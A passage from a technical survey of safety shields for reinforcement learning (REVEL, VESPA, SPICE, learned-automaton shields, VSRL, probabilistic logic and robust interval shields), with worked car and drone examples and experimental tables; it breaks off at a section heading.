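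The proofs use abstract interpretation, which simulates the system with sets of states instead of single states. For example, suppose the car starts 30 to 31 metres from the wall at 19 to 20 m/s, and g brakes at a constant rate between 7 and 8 m/s². After half a second, its speed is between 15 and 16.5 m/s and its distance from the wall is between 20.9 and 22.5 metres. These ranges cover every starting state and braking rate. Continuing this way shows that the car always stops at least 1.4 metres from the wall, so all these policies are safe.

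Now suppose the network brakes more gently, and an imitation step lowers the rate from 7.2 to 6.5 m/s². At that rate the car could need 30.8 metres to stop, so REVEL moves the rate back to 7. It then checks rates around 7 and finds that those between 6.7 and 7.5 are safe, so the next step can lower the rate to 6.7. The ranges move with the policy but always exclude unsafe rates.

An invariant safe set guarantees safety indefinitely, but the experiments required only that the policy could not violate the safety rule within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ.

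### How good the shields become

Anderson and colleagues also derived a regret bound, which limits how much worse REVEL's shields are on average than the best safe symbolic policy, g\*. If J is the expected cost of a policy and training produces T shields, the bound is

E[(1/T) Σ J(gₜ)] − J(g\*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, β is their sampling bias, and ε is the error in the projection step. L measures how quickly the gradient of J can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield intervenes at a given step. Producing more shields reduces only the 1/T term, so the shields may never become as good as g\* if projection is inaccurate or the shield intervenes often.

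The intervention rate matters because the network learns nothing from a step in which g chose the action. The training gradient leaves those steps out. Each of them would have contributed a limited amount, so the resulting error is at most proportional to ζ. (The published proof carries an additional constant that does not shrink with ζ, but this simpler argument avoids it.)

The bound assumes that J is convex over the space of policies, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning. It also applies to the symbolic shields, while the agent runs the combined policy h. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how often the agent executed the network's action, which would show how large ζ was in practice. The published tables do not include this figure.

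### Results on ten small tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the road tasks, a car must reach a destination without exceeding a speed limit, and in the obstacle tasks, a robot must avoid a forbidden area. The other two tasks are swinging up a pendulum and following another car. All ten involve simple objects moving in at most two dimensions, so four variables would be enough for the position and velocity of the vehicle or robot.

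The experiments compared REVEL with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm, with an added penalty for violations. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for both baselines, and how long REVEL spent on training the network and on synthesising shields.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network | REVEL: shields |
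|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road, one dimension | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle on the route | 96.0 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
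| Lap around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.0 | 673.0 | 1,097 s | 56 s |

Both baselines violated the safety rules in eight of the ten tasks, whereas REVEL's proofs rule out violations as long as the worst-case model is correct. The baselines started with neither this model nor a verified shield, so they had to learn about safety from their own violations. REVEL's guarantee usually did not reduce performance much. REVEL performed similarly to or better than DDPG in seven tasks and only slightly worse in two. It performed better than CPO in four tasks and only slightly worse in two others.

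A version of REVEL that never updated its initial shield is a fairer comparison because it had the same information. Full REVEL outperformed it in four of the ten tasks, with large margins in two of them, the one-dimensional noisy road and mountain car. The mountain-car result is somewhat uncertain because the reviewer who asked about the network's actions had noted that the fixed shield did much better in the submitted version of the paper.

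In the cruise-control runs that Anderson and colleagues plotted, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first. The cars trained with DDPG and CPO braked too late or too weakly and hit the car in front. REVEL's car closed the gap faster than the one with the fixed shield and still avoided a crash. On the route with an obstacle, the path bent sharply where the fixed shield took over from the network, while REVEL followed a smooth path.

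### How much verification REVEL saves

Shield synthesis took less than a tenth of the training time for the pendulum and cruise control, which had simple safety rules, but averaged 87% in the other eight tasks. Anderson and colleagues defend the extra computation by pointing out that the network verifiers of the time could not verify a single network from their benchmarks in half an hour, which made verifying the network after every update infeasible.

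But REVEL's own proofs were also slow. It synthesised five new shields in each training run, and each took about 85 minutes on average on the two-dimensional noisy road. In seven of the eight harder tasks, the average was more than half an hour. Synthesis includes a search and many intermediate proofs, so these times are not directly comparable with the time needed to verify a finished network. They do suggest that REVEL was feasible mainly because it needed only five shields per run, and less because each was easy to verify.

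A fixed shield avoids even this computation, and REVEL showed no clear advantage over it in six of the ten tasks. One NeurIPS reviewer asked twice for a comparison of computing time between a fixed shield and an updated one, the second time after the researchers had replied. Less than a minute of synthesis is easy to justify for a task like cruise control, but the more than seven hours needed for the two-dimensional noisy road would be worthwhile only if performance improved substantially.

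These results are from 2020, and network verifiers have improved since the half-hour failure. In ARCH-COMP, for example, CORA completed its proof for the quadrotor in 33 seconds, although a network that keeps learning would need such a proof after every update.

### Objections to REVEL

The safety of h depends only on g and φ, so h stays safe even if the neural network copies the initial shield poorly. Anderson explains in his thesis that this holds even if the imitation algorithm fails to converge. A poor copy outputs more actions that would leave φ, and g replaces them, which may make the agent perform worse and learn more slowly. The reviewer who asked about the network's actions had also objected that the lift step could make the agent unsafe if the network did not copy a safe shield exactly, but withdrew the objection after the researchers' reply and a discussion with the other reviewers.

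The worst-case model is a more serious problem. Anderson and colleagues built a piecewise linear model by hand for each of the ten tasks, replacing curved functions with upper and lower linear bounds. For example, between 0 and 90 degrees, the sine of x (in radians) lies above the line 2x/π and below both x and 1. At 45 degrees, these bounds allow any value between 0.5 and 0.785, while the true value is 0.707. The verifier has to treat every value in this range as possible, which makes the shield more cautious. Using more line segments narrows the range but gives the verifier more cases to check.

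Two reviewers questioned whether such models would be available for real problems. Anderson later developed SPICE, which learns the model from data but guarantees safety only with high probability. REVEL also needs an initial shield that the designer has proved safe, so it can't be used if nobody can find one.

Piecewise linear shields scale poorly with the number of state variables. Splitting the range of each variable once creates 2ⁿ regions for n variables, or 4,096 for a 12-variable quadrotor. REVEL can use fewer regions, but it must then find a single linear function that is safe throughout each one. If no such function exists, or the verifier cannot prove one safe, φ has to be smaller, which gives the network less freedom. A simple shield may therefore keep the agent safe but limit its performance.

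Anderson and colleagues hoped that faster repeated verification would allow more expressive shields. Some neurosymbolic methods learn explainable policies without imitating a network, but according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, they need either carefully designed building blocks or a large language model to explain the result.

The last method in Anderson's 2023 thesis relies on neural networks for safety and gives up much of the symbolic structure to handle more complex environments. He reports that it can handle a much wider range of environments, but its guarantees are weaker.

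### Verifying and repairing trees directly

A symbolic policy could also do the whole task itself, as in VIPER, if training made it capable and safe. König and colleagues take this approach in VESPA. They start with decision trees trained by reinforcement learning without a neural teacher, and use failed proofs to improve them.

The verifier begins with a set containing all starting states. It cuts this set along the tree's thresholds so that each piece gets a single action, then calculates where each piece goes in one step. It repeats this for up to 200 steps. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm traces it back several steps, to a point where the agent may still be able to avoid the failure. Half of the new training episodes then start from such states, and the verifier checks the retrained tree.

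In the mountain-car task, the property to prove was that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original trees had this property. After at most five rounds of retraining, VESPA produced a proven policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the same procedure without counterexamples. Average return rose from 84 to 92 with both procedures.

The cart-pole task was harder, although it has only four state variables. VESPA raised the average number of steps it could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without counterexamples. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. Average return fell from 496 to 423, but only to 477 without counterexamples. König and colleagues think this may be because the retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the return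 covered up to 500 steps.

The memory problem shows that a small symbolic policy can be hard to verify. Even a tree with two leaves can cut every set in two at each step, so the number of pieces can double each time. VESPA discards duplicates and pieces that lie inside others, but the number can still become too large. If a neural policy changes its action smoothly, the verifier does not have to cut sets this way. CORA's proof for the neural cart-pole policy in ARCH-COMP covered 500 decisions, though only from a much smaller set of starting states than the original. The two cart-pole tasks differ, so this does not show that networks are easier to verify than trees, but the number of nodes is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

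## Learned symbolic models and logical rules as shields

REVEL and VESPA both need a symbolic policy that a verifier can prove safe. A shield can instead use a symbolic safety model or safety rule, from which a program works out which actions are safe in the current state. An algorithm can learn parts of the model from data, so the designer doesn't have to write a worst-case model by hand as for REVEL, but the safety guarantee is then weaker.

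### Weakest preconditions

The main tool is the weakest precondition, which Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s in research on proving programs correct. Suppose a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive. The result is positive exactly when x > −1 beforehand, so x > −1 is the weakest precondition. The condition x > 5 would also be sufficient, but it excludes other inputs that give a positive result.

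Shielding treats one step of the environment as the program. The weakest precondition of a property then holds for a current state and action exactly when every next state possible under the model has the property. For the car, the weakest precondition of v² ≤ 16d is the inequality (v + 0.5a)² ≤ 16(d − 0.5v − 0.125a), which replaces a table of 24,000 cells.

Checking one step ahead is enough here only because v² ≤ 16d already describes an invariant safe set. A designer without such a set can instead require that the car be able to avoid the wall for the next H steps, and calculate which accelerations make that possible. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, H = 3 allows even +4 m/s², because a car that then brakes fully hits the wall only during the fourth step. With H = 4, the acceleration may be at most −1.14 m/s², and with H = 5 at most −3.56 m/s². The correct limit is −3.80 m/s², so even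 five steps are slightly too few.

### SPICE: conditions from a learned model

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, built a shield called SPICE that uses this calculation with a model learned from data. It works in four steps:

1. **Learn.** SPICE records transitions in the real environment and fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The experiments used a piecewise linear model.
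2. **Approximate.** Near the current state and the proposed action, it replaces the model with x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ. Here x is the state and u the action, and Δ is an unknown error whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
3. **Compute the condition.** It starts from the requirement that the next H states are safe and works backwards. At each step it replaces a future state with the formula for it and assumes the worst possible error. In the end, only the current state and the next H actions remain.
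4. **Project.** A quadratic program finds a sequence of H actions that satisfies the condition and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The agent executes that first action.

SPICE repeats steps 2 to 4 at every decision and refits the model as new data come in.

The paper gives the example of a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes by 0.1a per step, plus an error of at most 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. In the worst case, the speed after the first step is 0.91 + 0.1a₀, so a₀ can be at most 0.9. After the second step it is 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁, so a₀ + a₁ can be at most 0.8. If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the closest safe action is 0.9, followed by slight braking. (The paper's own answer is 0.8, which is correct only if the car can't brake at the second step.)

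The conditions stay linear because the approximation is linear and the safe region is a polyhedron, a shape bounded by flat faces. If the safe region surrounds an obstacle, SPICE divides it into several polyhedra. With four polyhedra and a horizon of five steps, the agent could follow 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of polyhedra. SPICE avoids this growth by requiring the agent to stay in one polyhedron for the whole horizon, which leaves four quadratic programs to solve. This requirement rules out some safe plans. It rules out fewer if the polyhedra overlap, because the agent can switch between them in the overlap.

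### How the learned model changes the guarantee

SPICE's guarantee is approximate, unlike REVEL's worst-case guarantee. Anderson and colleagues prove that if the model's error exceeds ε with probability at most δ at each step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 99.5% after five steps.

The theorem covers only the H steps of the horizon. It also assumes that the linear approximation is sound for every state the agent could reach in that time, and that the quadratic program has a solution at every step. The car with H = 3 violates the last assumption, because after the shield has allowed +4, no action can keep the car away from the wall for another three steps. In such cases SPICE switches to a simple backup controller that can't always guarantee safety.

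A longer horizon does not always help, because the errors add up. In the speed example, the shield had to reserve 0.01 for the first step and 0.02 for the second. On several tasks, very long horizons led to more violations because the accumulated error grew so large that the shield could not prove any action safe. A horizon of one step also did badly, and the researchers settled on five steps for all tasks.

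The agent has no shield when it collects its first data, because there is no model yet. The researchers suggest starting with a conservative handwritten model and refining it later.

### SPICE against a neural safety critic

The experiments used the same ten tasks as REVEL, and one baseline was again CPO. The other baseline replaced SPICE's symbolic shield with a neural safety critic and kept the rest of the program the same, which directly tests the symbolic part against a neural alternative. The critic is a network that learns to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. The table shows the number of violations during training.

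| Task | CPO | Neural safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Lap around an obstacle | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
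| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |

Anderson and colleagues report that the critic had 3.8 times as many violations as SPICE, using the geometric mean of the ratios across tasks. Two tasks, mountain car and the obstacle beside the route, account for almost all of this advantage. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The critic did better than SPICE in three tasks, and the researchers suggest this was because the linear approximation may have been too inaccurate and because the critic can learn about dangers more than five steps away.

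The paper shows rewards only as curves. In most tasks SPICE came close to CPO, and it did about as well as the critic. The researchers describe the loss of reward as relatively modest.

The researchers argue that SPICE needs less data because it has to learn only what happens in one step and can calculate the rest, whereas a critic has to learn from runs that end badly. The violation counts give this argument some support. The paper doesn't report how long a decision takes, only that each training run stopped after 48 hours. The researchers left out MPC-RCE, another method with a learned model, because it was so slow that it finished an average of 162 episodes in two days.

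### Learning a finite model from traces

If the environment has a finite number of relevant situations, an algorithm can learn an automaton or a small Markov decision process and compute an ordinary shield from it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) did this for agents crossing slippery grids with pits.

The designer supplies an abstraction that keeps only what matters for safety. In these grids, it reduced the agent's position to the type of terrain and the directions in which a pit was next to the agent. Every run then becomes a trace, a sequence of these observations and the agent's actions. The learning algorithm, IOAlergia, turns the traces into a model:

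1. It arranges all traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how often the agents took each branch.
2. It merges two nodes of the tree if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happened after them.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities.

Suppose agents fell into a pit 20 of the 100 times they moved right from one icy tile, and 9 of the 50 times they moved right from another. The rates, 20% and 18%, are close enough that the algorithm can treat the two tiles as one state with a risk of about 19%. The shield can therefore apply what agents learned at one pit to similar pits.

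The agent started without a shield. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learned a new model from all traces so far and used Tempest to compute a new shield. The shield looked two steps ahead and blocked any action whose probability of staying safe was less than 95% of that of the safest available action. If the effect of an action in some state was missing from the data, the program treated the action as changing nothing during training, so that the agent could still explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating such an action as unsafe.

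They tested the method on three grid layouts in eight sizes each and repeated every experiment 30 times. In the layout with walls, the shielded agents learned to reach the goal of the largest grid in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000. In the zigzag layout, where the direct route runs past pits, the shield also helped in the larger grids. It made almost no difference in the three smallest grids of these two layouts, or in any grid of the third layout, where the pits were farther from the best paths.

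In the walled grids, the shield's benefit depended on how large the learned model was relative to the grid. In the three smallest grids, the model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, so it could not simplify the grid. This can happen because the abstraction gives several tiles the same description. To predict what comes next, the model has to tell these tiles apart using the agent's earlier observations, which takes extra states. In the larger grids, the model was smaller than the grid, and the shield reduced violations more as the difference grew.

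The only baseline was the same Q-learning algorithm without a shield, so the experiments don't show whether a neural safety critic would have done as well. The comparison also favoured the shielded agent, because the shield's model used the terrain and the neighbouring pits, while the unshielded agent observed only its coordinates. The method can't prevent early accidents, because the agent must fall into some pits before the model can include them. In the fourth-smallest zigzag grid, shielded agents kept falling in until about episode 7,000.

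*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), by Waga and colleagues, also learns an automaton while the agent trains, but a deterministic one called a Mealy machine. Its algorithm requires that the same sequence of inputs always produce the same output. A slippery tile breaks this requirement, since the same move sometimes succeeds and sometimes ends in a pit.

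### Verified rules with an object detector

A symbolic rule needs symbolic inputs, such as the distance to an obstacle, but many agents receive only camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a system, VSRL, that gets symbolic inputs from images using an object detector, which is a neural network that finds the positions of objects.

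The detector only needs to recognise the objects that matter for safety. The researchers trained it by pasting one picture of each of these objects onto a background in many positions and rotations. The policy still receives the whole image, so it can learn to collect rewards from objects that the detector ignores.

The rule is a condition on the action that comes with a proof from KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind justified speculative control. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the condition is

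2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where B is the maximum braking rate, T the time between decisions and ε an allowance for errors in the detected position. With B = 8, T = 0.5 and ε = 0, this is the car inequality again, except that it excludes the exact boundary. With an allowance of half a metre, the limit on the car's acceleration tightens from −3.80 to −4.20 m/s². If the proposed action fails the test, VSRL substitutes a random safe one.

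Hunt and colleagues prove that every state stays safe if the detection error never exceeds its bound, the model of the dynamics is correct, and a safe action is always available. They compared VSRL with unshielded PPO in four simple simulated worlds and reported medians over at least four runs.

| Task | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: unsafe actions | PPO: reward | VSRL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
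| Collecting and avoiding symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new dirt, which the agent can remove for more reward. Maximising reward therefore encourages collisions, which the shield makes impossible.

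PPO had neither the verified equations nor the detector, so the zeros show mainly that the shield worked as intended in these worlds. Hunt and colleagues did not compare VSRL with another shield or a learned safety critic, or measure how much computation the symbolic rule saves. They note that the detector slowed every task.

### Probabilistic logic shields

A detector usually outputs a probability, such as 0.8 for "obstacle ahead". A rule that accepts only true or false has to round this number. An obstacle with a probability of 0.4 then counts as absent, and the shield treats driving on as perfectly safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, avoid rounding by writing the shield in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities. The program has three parts:

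- the probabilities with which the policy would choose each action,
- facts about the surroundings, with probabilities that come from neural networks, and
- rules written by the designer, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9".

From these, ProbLog calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then replaces the policy π with

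π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the sum of P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) over all actions. This is the probability of each action given that the outcome is safe. If every P(safe | s, a) is 0 or 1, the formula is the same as masking.

Suppose a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. The detector reports an obstacle with probability 0.8, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Braking is always safe.

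| | Policy | Probability of safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.53 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

The two products add up to 0.424, the probability that the original policy is safe. Shielding raises this probability to 0.53 × 0.28 + 0.47 × 1, or about 0.62. Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as the rules define safety.

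A probabilistic logic shield can still leave a policy very dangerous. The shielded car accelerates more than half the time, although this is likely to cause a crash. If the original policy accelerates with probability 0.99, the shield lowers this only to about 0.97. A shield with a threshold would have blocked acceleration in both cases. This kind of shield therefore depends on training to make the policy itself safer.

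### Gradients through the rules

Training can do this because ProbLog computes with sums and products, which are differentiable. Yang and colleagues combine two gradients. The first is the usual policy gradient, but computed through the shield so that it improves π⁺ instead of π. This avoids the mismatch between proposed and executed actions.

The second gradient reduces the loss −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero only if the shielded policy is certain to be safe. In the example, lowering the policy's own probability of accelerating from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the safety of the shielded policy from 0.62 to 0.84. The gradient points in this direction even if the car never accelerates, because the rules assign a risk to every available action. A coefficient α sets the weight of this loss relative to the reward.

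Yang and colleagues also claim that the method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. They rely on the policy gradient theorem, but for neural networks this theorem generally supports only convergence to a local optimum. The method works only with discrete actions.

They tested the probabilistic shield on two games in which an agent collects stars among fires and on a car-racing game in which the car must stay off the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The baselines were PPO and a version of Hunt and colleagues' shield that used the same sensors and rules but rounded the sensor values. With noisy sensors, the probabilistic shield had 51% fewer violations than PPO and 25% fewer than the rounding shield. Its return was 4.5% higher than PPO's and 6.5% higher than the rounding shield's. These differences appeared even though the sensors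 were more than 99% accurate. Even with perfect sensors, the probabilistic shield had 26% fewer violations than the rounding shield, so noise explains only part of its advantage.

In the car-racing game, the rounding shield had 18% more violations than PPO even with perfect sensors, which points to another cause. The rules covered where the grass was but not how fast the car was moving, so they allowed actions that left the car unable to turn in time. Hunt and colleagues' verified equations include speed, and nothing similar happened in their tests. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rules that leave out the dynamics than against shields that block actions outright.

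The only non-symbolic baseline in these experiments was PPO, which had no safety sensors. Yang and colleagues did not test a neural network that received the same sensor readings and learned the risks itself. Their results show that adding the shield, rules and sensors together helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from the rules.

### The cost of looking further ahead

The rules can cover several steps if the agent has sensors for more distant cells and the program describes how dangers move. Yang and colleagues measured how much computation this takes in their version of Pacman. ProbLog translates the rules once into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, then evaluates it with new sensor values. Violations are normalised, so only the differences between columns matter.

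| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Size of the circuit | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Translation | 0.29 s | 0.70 s | 1.70 s | 15.94 s |
| Evaluation | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |
| Violations | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | not tested |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about a fifth, and a third step reduced them further. At four steps, one evaluation took 27 seconds, so running one at each of the 600,000 training steps would take about 190 days. Evaluating the symbolic rule takes little compute only for the immediate future, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in other model-based shields.

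Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, keep the rules to one step and let a neural network learn the rest. Their agent chooses between options, which are short routines such as "drive north to the next junction". The shield needs the probability that a whole option is safe. If the option takes three steps that are safe with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, the agent doesn't know in advance which states it will pass through, so a critic learns the expected value of this product:

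P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))].

Here o is the option, a is its first action, s′ is the next state and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for s towards the value that the right-hand side gives for the observed s′. This update requires no model of the dynamics, and the logical rule only has to supply the one-step probability. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula Yang and colleagues use for actions.

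Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps of a simulated city, with ten random seeds each. On the smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step, to imitate inertia. Compared with the one-step shield, the new shield reduced violations by 75% when the critic learned during training and by 98% when it was trained beforehand. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison because a critic trained beforehand has already had a separate round of experience. On the larger map, agents with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

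Ascari and colleagues also tested non-symbolic methods with the same four options. Compared with an agent that had a cost constraint instead of a shield, the critic that learned during training reduced violations by 80% on the smaller map and 83% on the larger one. This is a better test than a comparison with plain PPO, because both agents could drive from junction to junction. But the shielded agent also had sensors for pedestrians and forbidden zones, and the researchers assumed that the sensors were noise-free and the rules were correct. Under those conditions, the rule's one-step output is always 0 or 1, and a critic trained directly on observed violations would receive much the same signal. The experiment did not include such a critic, so it can't separate the benefit of the logical rule from that of learning to look ahead.

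The learned critic also gives no guarantee. Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation for option safety has a unique solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but a neural network only approximates that solution. Like other shields with a limited horizon, this one ignores any danger beyond its horizon, which is the end of the option.

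## Guarantees when the model or the sensors are wrong

Ascari and colleagues assumed that their sensors were free of noise and their rules were correct. Every shield's proof depends on assumptions like these, and if one is false, the car can crash even though the proof is correct. The model may have the wrong dynamics or omit a hazard, or the software may match the sensor data to the wrong state of the model.

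### Weak brakes, missing hazards and misread distances

Suppose worn pads reduce the car's braking from the assumed 8 m/s² to 6 m/s². The car can then stop in time only if v² ≤ 12d. At 30 metres and 20 m/s it can't, because 400 exceeds 360. The shield still applies v² ≤ 16d, so it classifies the state as safe.

Even if the car brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. After one second of braking, the car is 13 metres from the wall at 14 m/s and still passes the shield's test (196 ≤ 208). It first fails half a second later, with 6.75 metres left. Comparing predictions with measurements would reveal the fault sooner, since the model predicts 16 m/s after the first half second and the speedometer shows 17. Justified speculative control includes a monitor of this kind. Even that warning comes too late here, because the car was already going too fast to stop in time when it started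 braking. To allow for worn brakes, a designer has to use v² ≤ 12d from the start, which limits a car with good brakes to 19 m/s at 30 metres instead of 21.9.

A model can also leave something out even if its numbers are accurate. The car's two equations don't include pedestrians, so the shield doesn't account for one stepping into the road, however precisely the brakes are measured.

The third kind of error is in the inputs. If the car is 24 metres from the wall but its detector reports 30, the shield compares 400 with 480 and lets the car brake gently. The car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever it does.

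### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

One remedy for wrong dynamics is to give the shield a range of models. An interval Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. It allows every choice of probabilities that respects the bounds and adds up to 1. The recursion for probabilistic shields then needs one change:

r_h(s) = min over actions a of max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′),

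where the maximum covers all the probabilities that the intervals allow. The agent picks an action, and an imagined opponent then picks the worst probabilities for it.

The inner maximum is easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.05 to 0.15, to a skid with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to a safe stop with probability 0.6 to 0.8. A skidding car has a 0.2 risk of crashing later. The algorithm first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses 0.75 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.25 to the most dangerous outcomes first. The crash gets 0.1, which brings it to its upper bound, and the skid gets the other 0.15. The worst-case risk is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2, whereas the midpoints of the intervals would give 0.14.

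The bounds come from counting. Suppose the agent has tried an action N times in some state, and a certain outcome followed in a fraction p of those attempts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true probability lies within p ± η with probability at least 1 − δ, where

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The guarantee requires all of the model's many intervals to hold at once, so the designer divides the acceptable probability of error among them.

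The drone in the windy grid has 30 uncertain transitions, two for hovering in each of the nine cells and two for flying north in each of the six lower ones. For all 30 intervals to hold with probability 90%, each may fail with probability 0.1/30, or 1/300. If a gust hit the drone in 100 of 1,000 attempts, then η = √(ln 600 / 2,000), which is about 0.057, so the probability of a gust lies between 0.043 and 0.157.

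With the exact gust probability of 0.1, flying north from cell A2 carries a risk of 0.01 (two gusts in a row), well within the threshold of 0.02. The table shows the risk that the shield must assume when it has only the counts. In every cell, gusts made up 10% of the attempts.

| Attempts per action in each cell | Gust probability | Worst-case risk of flying north from A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 0.279 | 0.078 |
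| 1,000 | 0.043 to 0.157 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 to 0.118 | 0.014 |

With 1,000 attempts, the shield blocks flying north from A2. This is the less risky of the two actions there, so the drone has no permitted action. The shield permits flying north, which is in fact safe, only after about 1,900 attempts.

### The price of confidence

Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% widens the drone's intervals by only 31%. To keep them at the same width, the designer needs 72% more attempts. Halving the width, however, takes four times as many attempts. A designer with a fixed amount of data can therefore raise the confidence by accepting a somewhat stricter shield.

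The number of states matters more than either, since every action in every state needs its own attempts. At 1,000 attempts per action in each state, a model with 118,000 states and four actions would need 472 million. Pooling the data from all cells would help the drone only if the wind is equally strong everywhere, a further assumption that could be wrong.

Better statistical methods also help. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, has an upper limit of about 0.131 for 100 gusts in 1,000 attempts, which is low enough to permit flying north from A2. But counting cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. If the drone meets no gust in 100 attempts, the upper limit on the gust probability is still 0.062.

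### Robust shields from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the risk-budget method to interval models. The limit on the expected next budget must now hold for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk of the whole run within its limit, both during and after training. The paper also proves that the shield is nearly optimal, meaning that any policy that is safe for every model in the intervals has a counterpart under the shield that earns almost as much reward.

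The designer needs a finite safety model and a way to sample every action in each of its states, for example with a simulator. The designer must also know either which transitions exist or the smallest probability, p_min, that any existing transition can have. With p_min, the designer can rule out further outcomes of an action once the lower bounds on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min. If p_min = 0.01, at the drone's confidence level, the same outcome would have to occur in all of about 640 attempts before the designer could exclude all others. The model can still miss a hazard rarer than p_min.

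The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs and Pacman. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and required 95% confidence. For comparison, they built a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact. This shield often led to high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently missed the required probability of safety. The robust shields met the requirement whenever they could be computed, but in a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals too wide to compute one. With more data, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

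Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds. An agent with a 5% risk per episode would complete 15 episodes safely almost half the time, so for small risks the proof is stronger evidence for these shields than the measurements are.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

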